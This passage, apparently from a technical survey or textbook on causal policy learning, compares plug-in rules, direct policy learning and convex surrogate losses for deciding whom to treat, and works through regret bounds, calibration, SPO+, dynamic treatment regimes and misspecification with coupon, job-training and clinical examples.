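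Without a restricted class of rules, the analyst could pick out the three customers with positive scores, for a total of 15. But individual scores are mostly noise, and such a rule gives no guidance about new customers. The problem persists in large samples. Tetenov's (2017) slides, *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, cite a theorem by Stoye that if a feature is continuous, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee does not shrink as the sample grows. No two customers have exactly the same features, so without further assumptions one customer's response is no evidence about another's. Tetenov lists two solutions, to assume that average outcomes vary with the features in a restricted way or to restrict the rules. The plug-in method takes the first approach, and direct policy learning takes the second.

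### The guarantee and what it requires

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call this method empirical welfare maximisation. They study it with inverse-propensity scores and known probabilities, as in a randomised experiment. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, restates their main result as

expected regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n).

Regret here is relative to the best policy in the class, not the best overall. M is the width of the range of possible outcomes, κ is a lower limit on the probability of either treatment, and C is a universal constant. The complexity of the class is measured by v, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest group of customers for which the class contains a rule matching every possible pattern of "treat" and "do not treat". Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways if the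 points are not in a row, but they cannot divide any four points in every way, so v = 3. For linear rules in p features, v = p + 1. For decision trees with L levels of splits, v is roughly of order 2^L · log p, so each extra level about doubles the data needed for the same guarantee.

The proof starts from a simple inequality. Let π* be the best policy in the class and π̂ the one with the highest estimated value. If π̂ comes out ahead of π* in the data but is really worse, the estimates must have overstated the value of π̂, understated that of π*, or both. Therefore

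V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · max |V̂(π) − V(π)|,

where the maximum is over all policies in the class. For a single policy the error is of order 1/√n, and searching the whole class multiplies it by about √v.

This argument does not require a correct model of τ. The effect can be too irregular for any regression to estimate well, and the policy class need not contain the best policy overall. If the analyst uses linear rules, the chosen rule still approaches the best linear rule as the data grow. Thresholding a misspecified regression does not guarantee this. When the model is correct, plug-in rules can converge faster than 1/√n, so direct policy learning gives up some speed in exchange for protection against a wrong model.

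The 1/√n rate is also the best possible under these assumptions. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that for any method, including those that fit an effect first, expected regret in some populations is at least about 0.03 · M · √(v/n) when n is at least 16v.

Whether regret within the class is the right measure depends on why the analyst chose the class. Opocher suggests asking what the decision-maker would do with unlimited data. An emergency service whose staff can only apply a short checklist would still want the best short checklist, but a firm that chose linear rules for convenience would want the best policy of any kind. The bound does not cover the difference between that policy and the best linear rule. If the analyst has no fixed class, the data can help choose one. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016), propose penalised welfare maximisation, which learns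 the best rule in each of a series of increasingly complex classes, then compares the rules after subtracting a penalty for complexity from each one's estimated welfare. One version in effect picks the class whose rule does best on data held back from the learning.

### Learning from records instead of experiments

With observational data the analyst has to estimate the probabilities of treatment, and the guarantee for inverse-propensity scores then generally weakens to a rate slower than 1/√n. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, recover the faster rate by using doubly robust scores. Their method has three steps:

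1. Divide the data into several equal parts. For each part, estimate the outcome models and the probabilities of treatment on all the others, so that no customer's own outcome affects the models used to score them.
2. Compute φ for every customer.
3. Find the policy in the class with the highest total score.

Under their conditions, regret relative to the best policy in the class is of order √(v·S/n), where S is the variance of the scores used to evaluate the best policy. Replacing M/κ with √S can make the bound much tighter, because a few customers with extreme outcomes or rare treatments can make M/κ very large while barely changing S.

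The bias of doubly robust scores depends on the product of the errors in the outcome models and in the estimated probabilities. Athey and Wager require this product to shrink faster than 1/√n, which it does if, for instance, each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). They prove that the remaining bias is then negligible for all policies in the class at once, so searching thousands of rules adds no more bias than evaluating one. Both the outcome models and the estimated probabilities have to converge to the truth, though they may do so slowly. So the claim that τ need not be modelled correctly holds in full only for experiments, where the known probabilities keep the scores right on average whatever the outcome models predict.

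The bound shows how regret shrinks but is of little use for predicting its size. The constant in Athey and Wager's theorem is 60. In the job-training data they analyse, √(S/n) is about $26 of quarterly income per person, so the bound exceeds $1,500 even for a class with v = 1, whereas the best rule they found gained about $90. The bound is also set by hard cases, where effects are about as large as the sampling error. When effects are much larger, it soon becomes clear whom to treat, and when they are much smaller, a wrong choice makes almost no difference.

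Athey and Wager were also motivated by the constraints on real policies. Police officers may need a rule they can apply in the field, a website may need a lookup table that responds instantly, and the law may forbid basing decisions on race or age. Thresholding a flexible estimate of τ rarely gives a rule that meets such constraints, but an analyst who optimises the decision directly can search only among rules that do. The analyst can still use race and age to correct for confounding in the first step and leave them out of the rule.

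### Good decisions from biased estimates

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that if only the decision matters, even an estimate that never converges to the true effect can be good enough. A firm may then do better with plentiful confounded records than with a small, expensive experiment.

Suppose a customer's true effect is 1 above the cut-off, so the firm should send a coupon. An experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. The firm's sales records give a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.2, but confounding biases it. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a wrong decision is as follows.

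| Source | Bias | Mean squared error | Chance of wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Records | −1.2 | 1.48 | 84% |
| Records | −0.8 | 0.68 | 16% |
| Records | −0.6 | 0.40 | 2% |
| Records | +2.0 | 4.04 | almost 0% |

With a bias of −1.2, the estimate is usually on the wrong side of the cut-off, and more data would make a wrong decision more likely. With a bias of −0.8 or −0.6, more data would not stop the estimate from being too low, but it would still bring the chance of a wrong decision to zero. The last row has the largest squared error but the best decisions, because its bias of +2 pushes the estimate further above the cut-off. For a customer whose effect is 1 below the cut-off, the same bias would almost guarantee a mistake.

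The argument therefore works under either of two conditions. The first is that the bias is too small to move estimates across the cut-off, and the larger data set reduces the variance enough to make up for it. The second is that confounding exaggerates existing differences, so the firm overestimates effects mainly where they are large. This could happen if a firm has been advertising to likely buyers and advertisements also work best on them.

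Fernández-Loría and Provost extend the argument to scores that do not estimate an effect, such as the probability that a customer will buy. These can work well if purchases and effects are correlated, purchases are easier to predict, and the firm only needs to rank customers. Such scores have done badly in retention campaigns, where contact can drive some customers away.

A firm cannot tell from confounded records alone which row of the table applies to it. Fernández-Loría and Provost accept this and recommend testing policies in randomised experiments, which usually takes far less data than training a model of individual effects. They also warn that correcting for confounding, as Athey and Wager do, can make decisions worse by adding variance. Athey and Wager's guarantee holds if the recorded features capture all confounding or the analyst has another valid way to identify the effect, but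 Fernández-Loría and Provost cite large advertising experiments as evidence that confounding often remains after such corrections.

They argue against judging estimates by their accuracy, which is not quite an argument for direct policy learning. A firm that thresholds a biased score still uses a plug-in rule, and the table shows that such a rule can work well.

### Finding the best rule

Searching for the best policy directly is hard because the estimated value is a step function. One can replace the step function with a convex loss, as the next section discusses, or search exactly in policy classes where that is feasible.

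For a rule with one cut-off on one feature, the running totals in the six-customer example give the exact answer. For a tree with two levels of splits, a program can try every possible first split and use running totals to find the best second split on each side. With 20 features and 10,000 customers, there are up to 200,000 possible first splits. Efficient code can handle this, but every further level multiplies the work. Athey and Wager use their software package, policytree, to search trees of one and two levels exactly.

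The usual shortcut for building a tree is to choose the best first split on its own and then the best split within each branch, but this can fail badly. In one of Athey and Wager's simulations, treatment helps people whose first two features have the same sign and harms everyone else. Splitting on either feature alone at zero leaves an average effect of zero on both sides, so a step-by-step search gains nothing by choosing either one first. An exact search over two-level trees finds the pattern given enough data.

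For linear rules, the analyst can turn the search into a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let zᵢ be 1 if the rule treats customer i and 0 if not, and let β be the weights on the features. The task is to maximise Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ subject to

−K(1 − zᵢ) < β·xᵢ ≤ K·zᵢ for every i,

where K is larger than any value β·xᵢ can take. If zᵢ = 1, the constraint forces β·xᵢ to be positive, and if zᵢ = 0, it forces it to be zero or negative. Standard solvers handle such problems by ruling out whole groups of solutions at once. Opocher describes a version by Viviano for people who influence one another's outcomes, which for many classes of policy also reduces to a mixed-integer programme.

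These programmes can take too long to solve completely, but a solver calculates how far the best rule it has found could be from the optimum. Athey and Wager's bound still holds if this gap is small compared with 1/√n. The bound does not cover methods that solve an easier problem instead, such as support vector machines or step-by-step tree growing.

### Reducing the noise in the scores

Inverse-propensity scores are noisy, especially where one treatment is rare and its weights are therefore large. Adding a subscription fee of 100 to everyone's profit also changes every score and can change which rule ranks first, even though it does not change which policy is best.

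Kitagawa and Tetenov suggest subtracting the average outcome first. Doubly robust scores instead subtract a prediction for each customer, so the weight multiplies only the unpredicted part of the profit.

Athey and Wager compared the two kinds of score on the job-training data, which cover 19,170 people in four Californian counties. Two-level trees learned from doubly robust scores raised estimated quarterly income by $91 per person over random assignment, compared with $43 for those learned from inverse-propensity scores. With one-level trees, the gains were $68 and $65. Each estimate has a standard error of $26, so the results favour doubly robust scores but are not conclusive. Doubly robust scores also cannot make up for poor overlap, because their formula still divides the unpredicted part of the outcome by the probability of treatment.

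Noise also makes the chosen rule look better than it is, because the search favours rules whose value the data happen to overstate. Athey and Wager therefore use cross-validation, learning a rule on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The result measures how well the procedure works on average, not how good any one rule is. Opocher describes a different safeguard, by Chernozhukov and colleagues, which chooses the rule with the highest lower confidence limit on its value. A rule with a slightly lower estimated value can then be chosen if its estimate is much more certain.

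### A rule without an effect size

A direct policy learner produces a list of whom to treat, but doesn't estimate how much each person gains. This is a serious drawback in medicine. For clinical trials, Xi and colleagues recommend first testing whether the effect varies between patients, and making individual recommendations only if it does. They then limit the share of treated patients whose benefit falls below a clinically meaningful margin. Both steps concern the size of effects, which a direct policy learner does not provide.

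An analyst who learns the rule directly can still recover part of this information from the scores. On held-out data, the average φ among people the rule treats estimates their average gain, and the average among the rest estimates what they would have gained from treatment. If the cost of treatment changes, the analyst can subtract the new cost from every score and repeat the search without collecting new data. The analyst can also fit τ separately and use it only to examine the rule. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a firm can assign treatments well without accurate effect estimates, but they still consider such estimates important for evaluating decisions, particularly when people ask how and why a decision was made.

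Group averages do not show whether the rule harms a minority of the people it treats. Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that direct policy learning, which operations researchers call decision rule optimisation, maximises average performance and does not account for how evenly a policy performs across different kinds of cases. If a simple decision tree cannot separate 50 patients whom a drug harms from 1,000 whom it helps, the rule with the highest estimated value may treat them all.

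## The case for a convex surrogate with the same optimum

The exact searches described in the previous section work for shallow trees, and for linear rules on moderate amounts of data. A firm with a million customers and hundreds of features needs something faster. The third approach replaces the step-shaped loss with a convex surrogate, which ordinary classification software can minimize. For a single treat-or-not decision and an unrestricted class of scores, almost any sensible convex loss works. The conditions are stricter when there are many options, and many convex losses fail altogether when decisions are made in sequence.

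### From policy value to weighted classification

Let φᵢ be customer i's score, built in any of the three ways described earlier, and let sᵢ be its sign. The highest conceivable total comes from treating exactly the customers with positive scores. A rule falls short of that total by |φᵢ| whenever it leaves out a customer with a positive score or treats one with a negative score. So

total score of treated customers = Σᵢ max(φᵢ, 0) − Σᵢ |φᵢ| · 1{the rule disagrees with sᵢ}.

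The first sum is the same for every rule, so maximising the estimated value means minimising the second. In the six-customer example, the positive scores add up to 15. A cut-off of four months leaves out a customer with a score of 4 and treats one with a score of −1, which reduces the total to 10. A cut-off of two months makes mistakes that subtract 5 and 1 from the 15, leaving 9.

Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to solving the weighted classification problem from the first section. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) notes that this holds for both inverse-propensity and doubly robust scores; only the weights differ.

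A rule that treats customers with f(x) > 0 agrees with the sign of the score when a = sᵢf(xᵢ) is positive. A surrogate method replaces the 0-1 loss, a step function of a, with a convex function ℓ(a) and minimises Σᵢ |φᵢ| ℓ(sᵢf(xᵢ)). The usual choices are hinge loss from the support vector machine, logistic loss from logistic regression, and exponential loss from AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

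### Where the minimum lies

Consider all the customers with features x. As in the first section, split the average score into a positive part g₊, the average of max(φ, 0), and a negative part g₋, the average of max(−φ, 0), so that τ(x) = g₊ − g₋. If f gives these customers the value a, their average loss is g₊ℓ(a) + g₋ℓ(−a). Dividing by g₊ + g₋ gives the conditional risk

C(a, η) = ηℓ(a) + (1 − η)ℓ(−a), where η = g₊/(g₊ + g₋).

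Here η is the share of the total weight that favours treatment, rather than the probability of a positive label as in ordinary classification. It exceeds one half exactly when τ(x) is positive.

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, choosing a with the wrong sign (or a = 0) leaves C strictly above its minimum. For example, suppose half the customers with features x have a score of 8 and the other half a score of −2. Then g₊ = 4, g₋ = 1, η = 0.8 and the effect is 3. With hinge loss, C equals 1 − 0.6a for a between −1 and 1, and its minimum is 0.4, at a = 1. If a is zero or negative, C is at least 1, reached at a = 0. The other common losses also lead to treatment, but with different values of a.

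| Loss | ℓ(a) | Best score for a given η | Best score at η = 0.8 | ψ(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − a) | 1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | 1 | r |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − a)² | 2η − 1 | 0.6 | r² |
| Exponential | exp(−a) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.69 | 1 − √(1 − r²) |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−a)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | 1.39 | at least r²/2 |

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. This condition is sufficient because the slope of C at a = 0 is (2η − 1)ℓ′(0). If η is above one half and ℓ′(0) is negative, C is still falling as a passes zero. Since C is convex, its lowest point must then be at a positive score. If η is below one half, the same argument puts the lowest point at a negative score.

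A kink at zero can make an otherwise reasonable-looking loss unusable. Bartlett and colleagues consider a loss equal to exp(−2a) for a ≤ 0 and exp(−a) for a > 0. It is strictly convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. As a result, C has its minimum at exactly zero for every η between one third and two thirds. The fitted score would give no guidance about customers for whom neither g₊ nor g₋ is more than twice the other, who are the hardest to decide about.

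### From excess loss to regret

The last column of the table shows the function ψ from the first section, which converts excess surrogate loss into a bound on mistakes. Tong Zhang proved a comparison of this kind for a range of convex losses in 2004, and Bartlett and colleagues extended it to every classification-calibrated loss. They also showed that no larger ψ would be valid for all distributions. To apply the result to policies, let w̄ be the average of |φ|. Then

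ψ(regret/w̄) ≤ (excess surrogate loss)/w̄.

Regret is at most the excess loss with hinge loss, and at most √(2w̄ × excess loss) with logistic loss. If w̄ is 10 and the excess loss is 0.05, the bounds are 0.05 for hinge loss and 1 for logistic loss.

This doesn't make hinge loss 20 times better, because the excess losses may shrink at different speeds. Bartlett and colleagues show that for losses with enough curvature, such as the quadratic, the excess over the best function in a suitable class can shrink faster than 1/√n. The conversion also improves for curved losses when few cases are near the cut-off. Under the margin condition with α = 1, the bound for quadratic loss in ordinary classification is proportional to the excess loss to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2. The analyst can benefit from this without knowing α.

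### Outcome-weighted learning

Medical statisticians took up this approach in 2012, when *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning*, by Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, proposed a way to find the best treatment for each patient. The method trains a support vector machine with the treatment each patient received as the label and the patient's outcome, divided by the probability of receiving that treatment, as the weight. If higher outcomes are better and none is negative, patients who did well count heavily as examples of how to treat similar patients, while those who did badly count little. This is the weighted classification described above, with inverse-propensity scores.

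Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimated rule approaches the best one as the data grow, and bound its regret in finite samples. They test the method in simulations and on data from patients with chronic depression. Their proof relies on a rich class of functions because, with hinge loss, the ideal score jumps from −1 to 1 at the boundary between patients who should be treated and those who should not, which no linear function can do.

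Adding a constant to every outcome changes inverse-propensity scores, and outcome-weighted learning shares this weakness. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a coupon, and one type of customer brings in 12 with it and 10 without it. The scores are +24 and −20, so g₊ = 12, g₋ = 10 and η is about 0.55, which makes the labels only slightly better than random. Subtracting 9 from every outcome changes the scores to +6 and −2 and raises η to 0.75, though the coupon's effect is still 2. If all outcomes are positive, a flexible model can also reduce the hinge loss to zero by recommending the treatment each person in the data happened to get.

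*Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues, 2015) lists several problems with the performance of outcome-weighted learning and proposes weighting patients by the difference between their actual and predicted outcomes instead. *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data* (Zhao, Laber and colleagues, 2019) combines convex surrogates with doubly robust scores, which also subtract predictions.

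### What the class of scores must contain

Calibration is about choosing the best score separately for each x, but an analyst has to pick a whole function from some class. Bennett and Kallus prove that if the class contains a function that minimises the surrogate loss over all functions, then every minimiser within the class gives the best policy overall. Any minimiser within the class must have a loss as low as that function's, so it also minimises the loss over all functions, and calibration ensures that it has the right sign.

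Bennett and Kallus call this condition correct specification. It is stronger than requiring the class to contain the best policy. With logistic loss, the class must contain the function log(g₊(x)/g₋(x)), which depends on the treatment effect, the noise in the scores and how the analyst built them. In the coupon example, this function equals log(12/10) = 0.18 for customers with an effect of 2 before the subtraction and log 3 = 1.10 after it. So a linear class may contain the right function for one kind of score but not for another, even though the best policy is the same for both.

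This weakens the claim that surrogates offer the benefits of direct policy learning for about as much computation as a regression. With known treatment probabilities, direct policy learning approaches the best policy in its class without needing a correct model of anything. The surrogate method again requires an assumption about the shape of a function, which is harder to judge than an assumption about τ because few analysts know what log(g₊/g₋) should look like. Bennett and Kallus warn that it may be unreasonable to expect correct specification from linear policies, but they consider it more plausible, at least approximately, for flexible classes such as neural networks.

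### Why minimising the surrogate wastes data

Bennett and Kallus show that minimising the surrogate loss generally does not make the best use of the data, even when the class is correctly specified. The same calculation is efficient in ordinary logistic regression, where the labels are all +1 or −1. A model for the score then determines the whole distribution of the labels given x, so minimising the loss is maximum likelihood. In policy learning, the scores φ also vary in size. Correct specification determines only the ratio g₊/(g₊ + g₋) at each x, and infinitely many distributions share that ratio. Minimising the weighted loss is therefore no longer maximum likelihood, even if the scores come from the most efficient estimates of policy value.

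If the model is correctly specified, the right parameters satisfy an equation at every x: the average slope of the weighted loss with respect to the score is zero among customers with those features. Minimising the loss over d parameters enforces only d weighted averages of these equations, and the weights don't depend on how noisy the scores are for different customers. An efficient method gives less weight to customers with noisier scores, much as weighted least squares does in regression.

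Bennett and Kallus propose a method of this kind, efficient surrogate policy risk minimisation (ESPRM). It trains the policy together with a second neural network that supplies the weights. Training alternates between adjusting the second network to find the weights that give the largest violation of the equations relative to the noise, and adjusting the policy to reduce that violation.

Bennett and Kallus compared ESPRM with ordinary minimisation of the logistic loss, using doubly robust scores for both. They simulated people with two features whose average outcomes were linear or quadratic functions of those features. For each of seven training sizes from 100 to 10,000, they drew 64 random scenarios of each kind. ESPRM's average regret was typically 10 to 20 per cent lower, except for neural-network policies in the quadratic scenarios, where the methods were roughly equal. None of the scenarios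 satisfied correct specification exactly, so the improvement does not depend on that assumption. A simpler version of the method, in which the analyst chooses the weighting functions in advance, was unstable and generally did badly.

Bennett and Kallus also used data from a large French experiment that offered unemployed people intensive counselling from either a public or a private agency. The aim was to decide who should go to which agency. They subtracted each programme's average success rate from its participants' outcomes, so that sending everyone to the same programme has a value of zero. They also dropped some people from the training data to create confounding. The table shows the average value of the learned policies over 64 random splits of the data, with 95 per cent intervals. Values are the number of extra people per 1,000 back at work within six months.

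| Policy class | Ordinary minimisation | ESPRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.96 ± 4.32 | 4.42 ± 3.78 | 5.38 ± 5.06 |
| Neural network | −1.75 ± 4.64 | 7.68 ± 3.16 | 9.42 ± 5.17 |

Ordinary minimisation did no better than ignoring people's features, while ESPRM produced a small gain. But all 64 splits reuse the same people, so the intervals may understate the uncertainty about how the methods would compare in a new population.

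### Regression as a surrogate

Squared error is Fisher consistent too, because its minimiser over all functions is τ(x). With unlimited data and no restriction on f, a firm would therefore send coupons to the same customers whether it used squared error, hinge loss or logistic loss. The case for hinge or logistic loss over squared error has to rest on limited data or a restricted f.

One argument is the previous section's complaint that regression fits differences that don't affect the decision. Hinge loss is zero for every a above 1, so it leaves more of the model's flexibility for customers whose treatment is in doubt. This helps only if customers far from the cut-off provide little useful information, unlike those in Hu and colleagues' one-feature example.

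The other surrogates also lack the reusable score that regression provides. A logistic score estimates log(g₊/g₋), and an ideal hinge score shows only which decision is better, so with either one the firm would have to refit the model whenever the cost of a coupon changed.

### Decisions with many options

A delivery firm choosing a route has more than two options, and some mistakes are worse than others. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) extends calibration to problems of this kind with any finite table of losses, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a surrogate to be calibrated. When there are too many options to list, as with routes through a city, a surrogate has to use the structure of the problem.

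Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, do this for decisions whose cost is linear in unknown quantities such as travel times. A decision w from a feasible set S costs c·w, where the vector c holds those quantities. The analyst fits a model to past records of the features x and the full vector c, and uses it to predict ĉ. The firm then takes the decision w*(ĉ) that would cost least if ĉ were true. The expected cost of w given x is E[c | x]·w, so the firm only needs to know the average of c given x. Squared error is therefore Fisher consistent here too, provided that only one decision is best for that average.

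The loss the firm cares about is c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c), the extra cost of acting on the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas call it the SPO loss, after their title. It jumps whenever a small change in ĉ changes the decision, so they replace it with a convex upper bound, the SPO+ loss:

max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w, plus 2ĉ·w*(c), minus c·w*(c).

The formula is easier to understand for a choice from a short list in which option 1 is really the cheapest. SPO+ is then the largest value of (cᵢ − c₁) − 2(ĉᵢ − ĉ₁) over all options i, including option 1, for which it is zero. The loss is zero if each option's predicted cost exceeds that of option 1 by at least half the true difference. The table shows three predictions for routes that really cost 10, 12 and 20.

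| Predicted costs | Squared error | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 12, 20 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 12, 12.5, 20 | 4.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 12, 40 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The second prediction leads to the best route but only narrowly, so it still has a positive SPO+ loss. The third is far off on the cost of a route that the firm should not take anyway, and this error adds nothing to the SPO+ loss. With two options whose costs always differ by the same amount, SPO+ reduces to hinge loss. SPO+ is practical to minimise for any decision problem the firm can already solve, because the slope needed for each training step comes from solving that problem once more with 2ĉ − c as the costs.

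Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ over all functions also minimises the SPO loss if, given x, the distribution of c is continuous and symmetric about its mean. They describe these conditions as mild, and normally distributed costs satisfy them, but profits from customers are often skewed. Take the customers from the first section, nine in ten of whom lose the firm 1 if they get a coupon while the tenth gains it 20. Let g be the predicted benefit of sending the coupon. The average SPO+ loss is

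0.9 · max(0, 1 + 2g) + 0.1 · max(0, 20 − 2g),

which is lowest at g = −½. The firm would send no coupons, although sending them to everyone would gain 1.1 per customer. Spreading the outcomes out slightly to make the distribution continuous would not change this.

Squared error and weighted hinge loss both make the right decision here. Weighted hinge loss does so because it gives a customer who earns the firm 20 twenty times as much weight as one who costs it 1. In SPO+, a larger gain only raises the predicted benefit at which the loss reaches zero. Until the loss reaches zero, each customer has the same influence on the fit, so the nine customers who each cost the firm 1 outweigh the one who earns it 20.

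*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) bounds the excess SPO loss in terms of the excess SPO+ loss for distributions that do meet suitable conditions. This bound is the counterpart of ψ, and it implies that a model fitted to enough data leads to nearly optimal decisions with high probability. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) develops a robust variant of SPO+ and proves that it is Fisher consistent with high probability, again under a centring condition.

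### Decisions in sequence

Patients with chronic diseases receive treatment in several stages, and a doctor can base each decision on how the patient responded to earlier treatments. A dynamic treatment regime is a list of rules, one for each stage. The inverse-propensity estimate of its value uses only the patients who received the recommended treatment at every stage. The estimate therefore contains a product of step functions, one for each stage, and a surrogate has to replace the whole product.

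Laha, Chapagain and colleagues (2025), in *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, study this problem for any number of stages and treatments per stage, when treatment probabilities are known. They maximise value instead of minimising loss, so their counterpart of a convex loss is a concave surrogate. They show that many concave surrogates, including hinge loss, are Fisher consistent for one decision but not once there are two stages. They also prove that no smooth surrogate can be both concave and Fisher consistent if it treats all options alike and depends only on the differences between their scores.

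Some other surrogates are Fisher consistent. Laha and colleagues consider products of non-negative surrogates, one for each stage. Roughly, such a product is Fisher consistent if and only if each factor is Fisher consistent for a single decision and the factors from the second stage onwards can take a wide enough range of values. Some smooth surrogates meet both conditions, so an algorithm can improve a regime by small adjustments. But these surrogates are not concave, so the algorithm may get stuck at a poor solution. Laha and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from several random points and using small random batches of data.

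Giving up concavity helps when the rules have to be simple, because these surrogates remain Fisher consistent within a restricted class, such as linear rules, as long as the class contains the best regime. This is weaker than correct specification with logistic loss, which requires the class to contain a particular score function. For rich classes such as neural networks, Laha and colleagues also prove that with some of their surrogates, regret shrinks at the best possible rate for ordinary binary classification under similar assumptions, if the algorithm gets close to the optimum.

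An analyst who wants to keep the problem convex can learn the last stage first and work backwards, using a single-decision surrogate at each stage. In one version, the analyst learns each earlier rule only from patients whose later treatments matched the rules already learned. With five stages and patients randomized equally between two treatments at each, about one patient in 16 is left for learning the first rule. Other versions keep more patients by using a model to predict how they would have done under the best later treatments, but this brings back the risk of a wrong model. In simulations by Laha and colleagues, learning all the stages together with a non-concave surrogate sometimes beat traditional methods when samples were large and those methods' models were likely to be wrong.

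## What happens when the allowed rules cannot represent the truth

Suppose a coupon raises profit per customer by 1, 1 and 10 in three equally large groups with x = 0, 1 and 2. The firm should send it to everyone, earning an average of 4 more per customer than if it sent none. A straight line fitted to these effects by least squares predicts −0.5, 4 and 8.5. If the firm sends the coupon only where the prediction is above zero, it leaves out the group with x = 0 and gains 11/3, or about 3.67, per customer across all three groups.

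More data would not help, because the analyst has fitted the line to the true effects. A straight line could still avoid the mistake. The score 1 + x is positive for all three groups, so thresholding it gives the best possible rule. Least squares gives a different line because this one predicts only 3 for group 2, which is 7 too low.

Misspecification is the first condition under which the three approaches can recommend different rules even with unlimited data. Direct policy learning picks the linear rule with the highest payoff, which is to treat everyone. The plug-in method picks the most accurate line, and the resulting rule leaves out group 0. A surrogate method may do either, depending on the loss and on the scores it can choose from.

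### How one group's effect changes another group's treatment

If we replace the effect of 10 with M, the line's prediction for group 0 is (7 − M)/6. When M is 1, the line fits perfectly. As M grows, the line gets steeper, and once M passes 7, the prediction for group 0 is negative. Throughout, the coupon's effect on group 0 stays the same and group 2 is worth treating.

Frauen and colleagues prove that two-stage estimators such as the DR-learner can fail in this way. When the final regression is restricted to a class of functions, the function in that class closest to the true effect may have a lower policy value than another. In their proof, the true effect is a step function of a single feature. They enlarge the effect where the fitted score already has the right sign, until the best fit has the wrong sign somewhere else.

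This result shows that such mistakes are possible, so a firm cannot conclude from it that its own score makes them. Some restricted classes of scores never produce them. If the firm sorts customers into fixed cells and fits one number to each, least squares gives the average effect in each cell. Treating the cells with a positive average is then the best rule that makes the same decision for everyone in a cell. Mistakes can arise when the prediction for one group depends on the effects in another, as it does when the firm fits a straight line.

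### Retargeting the fitted effect

Frauen and colleagues keep the two-stage structure but change what the second stage tries to fit. In essence, their score g minimises

(1 − γ) · E[(τ(X) − g(X))²] − γ · E[1{g(X) > 0} · τ(X)].

The first term is the error in the estimated effect, and the second is the part of the policy value that depends on the rule. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary effect estimation, and γ = 1 gives direct policy learning.

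In the three-group example, the least-squares line has a mean squared error of 4.5. The closest line that also treats group 0 predicts just over 0 for that group, 4.2 for group 1 and 8.4 for group 2, with an error of 4.6. Switching to it raises the error by 0.1 and the payoff by 1/3. The second line does better on the objective when γ/3 exceeds 0.1(1 − γ), that is, when γ is above 3/13, or about 0.23.

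That value of γ has no meaning outside the example, because the objective adds an accuracy term in squared pounds to a payoff term in pounds. If the firm measured profit in pence instead, the accuracy term would grow by a factor of 10,000 and the payoff term by a factor of 100, so γ would have to exceed 0.97 to have the same effect. Unless analysts standardise the outcomes, they cannot interpret γ as the share of weight on decisions.

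The payoff term is a step function of the score, so Frauen and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve. A steep curve stays close to the true payoff, but it is almost flat away from zero, so training barely moves a score that is well on the wrong side. A gentle curve lets training correct such scores, but it also rewards the model for raising scores that are already positive. Frauen and colleagues therefore let the steepness vary with the customer's features. Their three-stage algorithm starts with the usual estimates of outcomes and treatment probabilities and ends by fitting a neural network to the smoothed objective with this adaptive steepness.

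Frauen and colleagues report theoretical and experimental support for the method, but retargeting loses some of the plug-in method's advantages. The score is no longer the best available estimate of the effect, and it is tuned to one cut-off, so the firm has to refit it whenever the cost of a coupon changes. The analyst must also choose γ, and comparing policy values on held-out data to do so reintroduces the noise that makes direct policy learning hard.

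### Which surrogates rank restricted rules correctly

The previous section's guarantees for convex surrogates assumed that the class of scores contained the minimiser over all functions. Kitagawa and colleagues study which of these guarantees still hold when the law, fairness or the need for a simple rule excludes the best policy. They first restrict only which sets of customers the firm may treat. The score can take any value between −1 and 1, as long as the customers it selects form an allowed set.

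As before, let η be the share of the total weight |φ| at x that favours treatment, and let C(a, η) be the average surrogate loss when the score is a. If the rule treats customers with features x, the analyst can choose any a from 0 to 1, and the lowest loss is C⁺(η). If the rule leaves them out, a must be negative, and the lowest loss is C⁻(η). (When no negative score attains the minimum, C⁻ is the limit.) Adding a group to the treated set therefore changes the surrogate loss by the group's share of the weight times the gap

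ΔC(η) = C⁺(η) − C⁻(η).

The same step changes the weighted 0-1 loss, which is the loss the firm cares about, by the group's share times 1 − 2η. The two losses rank all sets of customers alike if ΔC is a positive multiple of 1 − 2η. No other form of ΔC guarantees this for every population. If the ratio of ΔC at two values of η differs from the ratio of 1 − 2η at those values, we can choose the sizes of the two groups so that treating both lowers one loss and raises the other.

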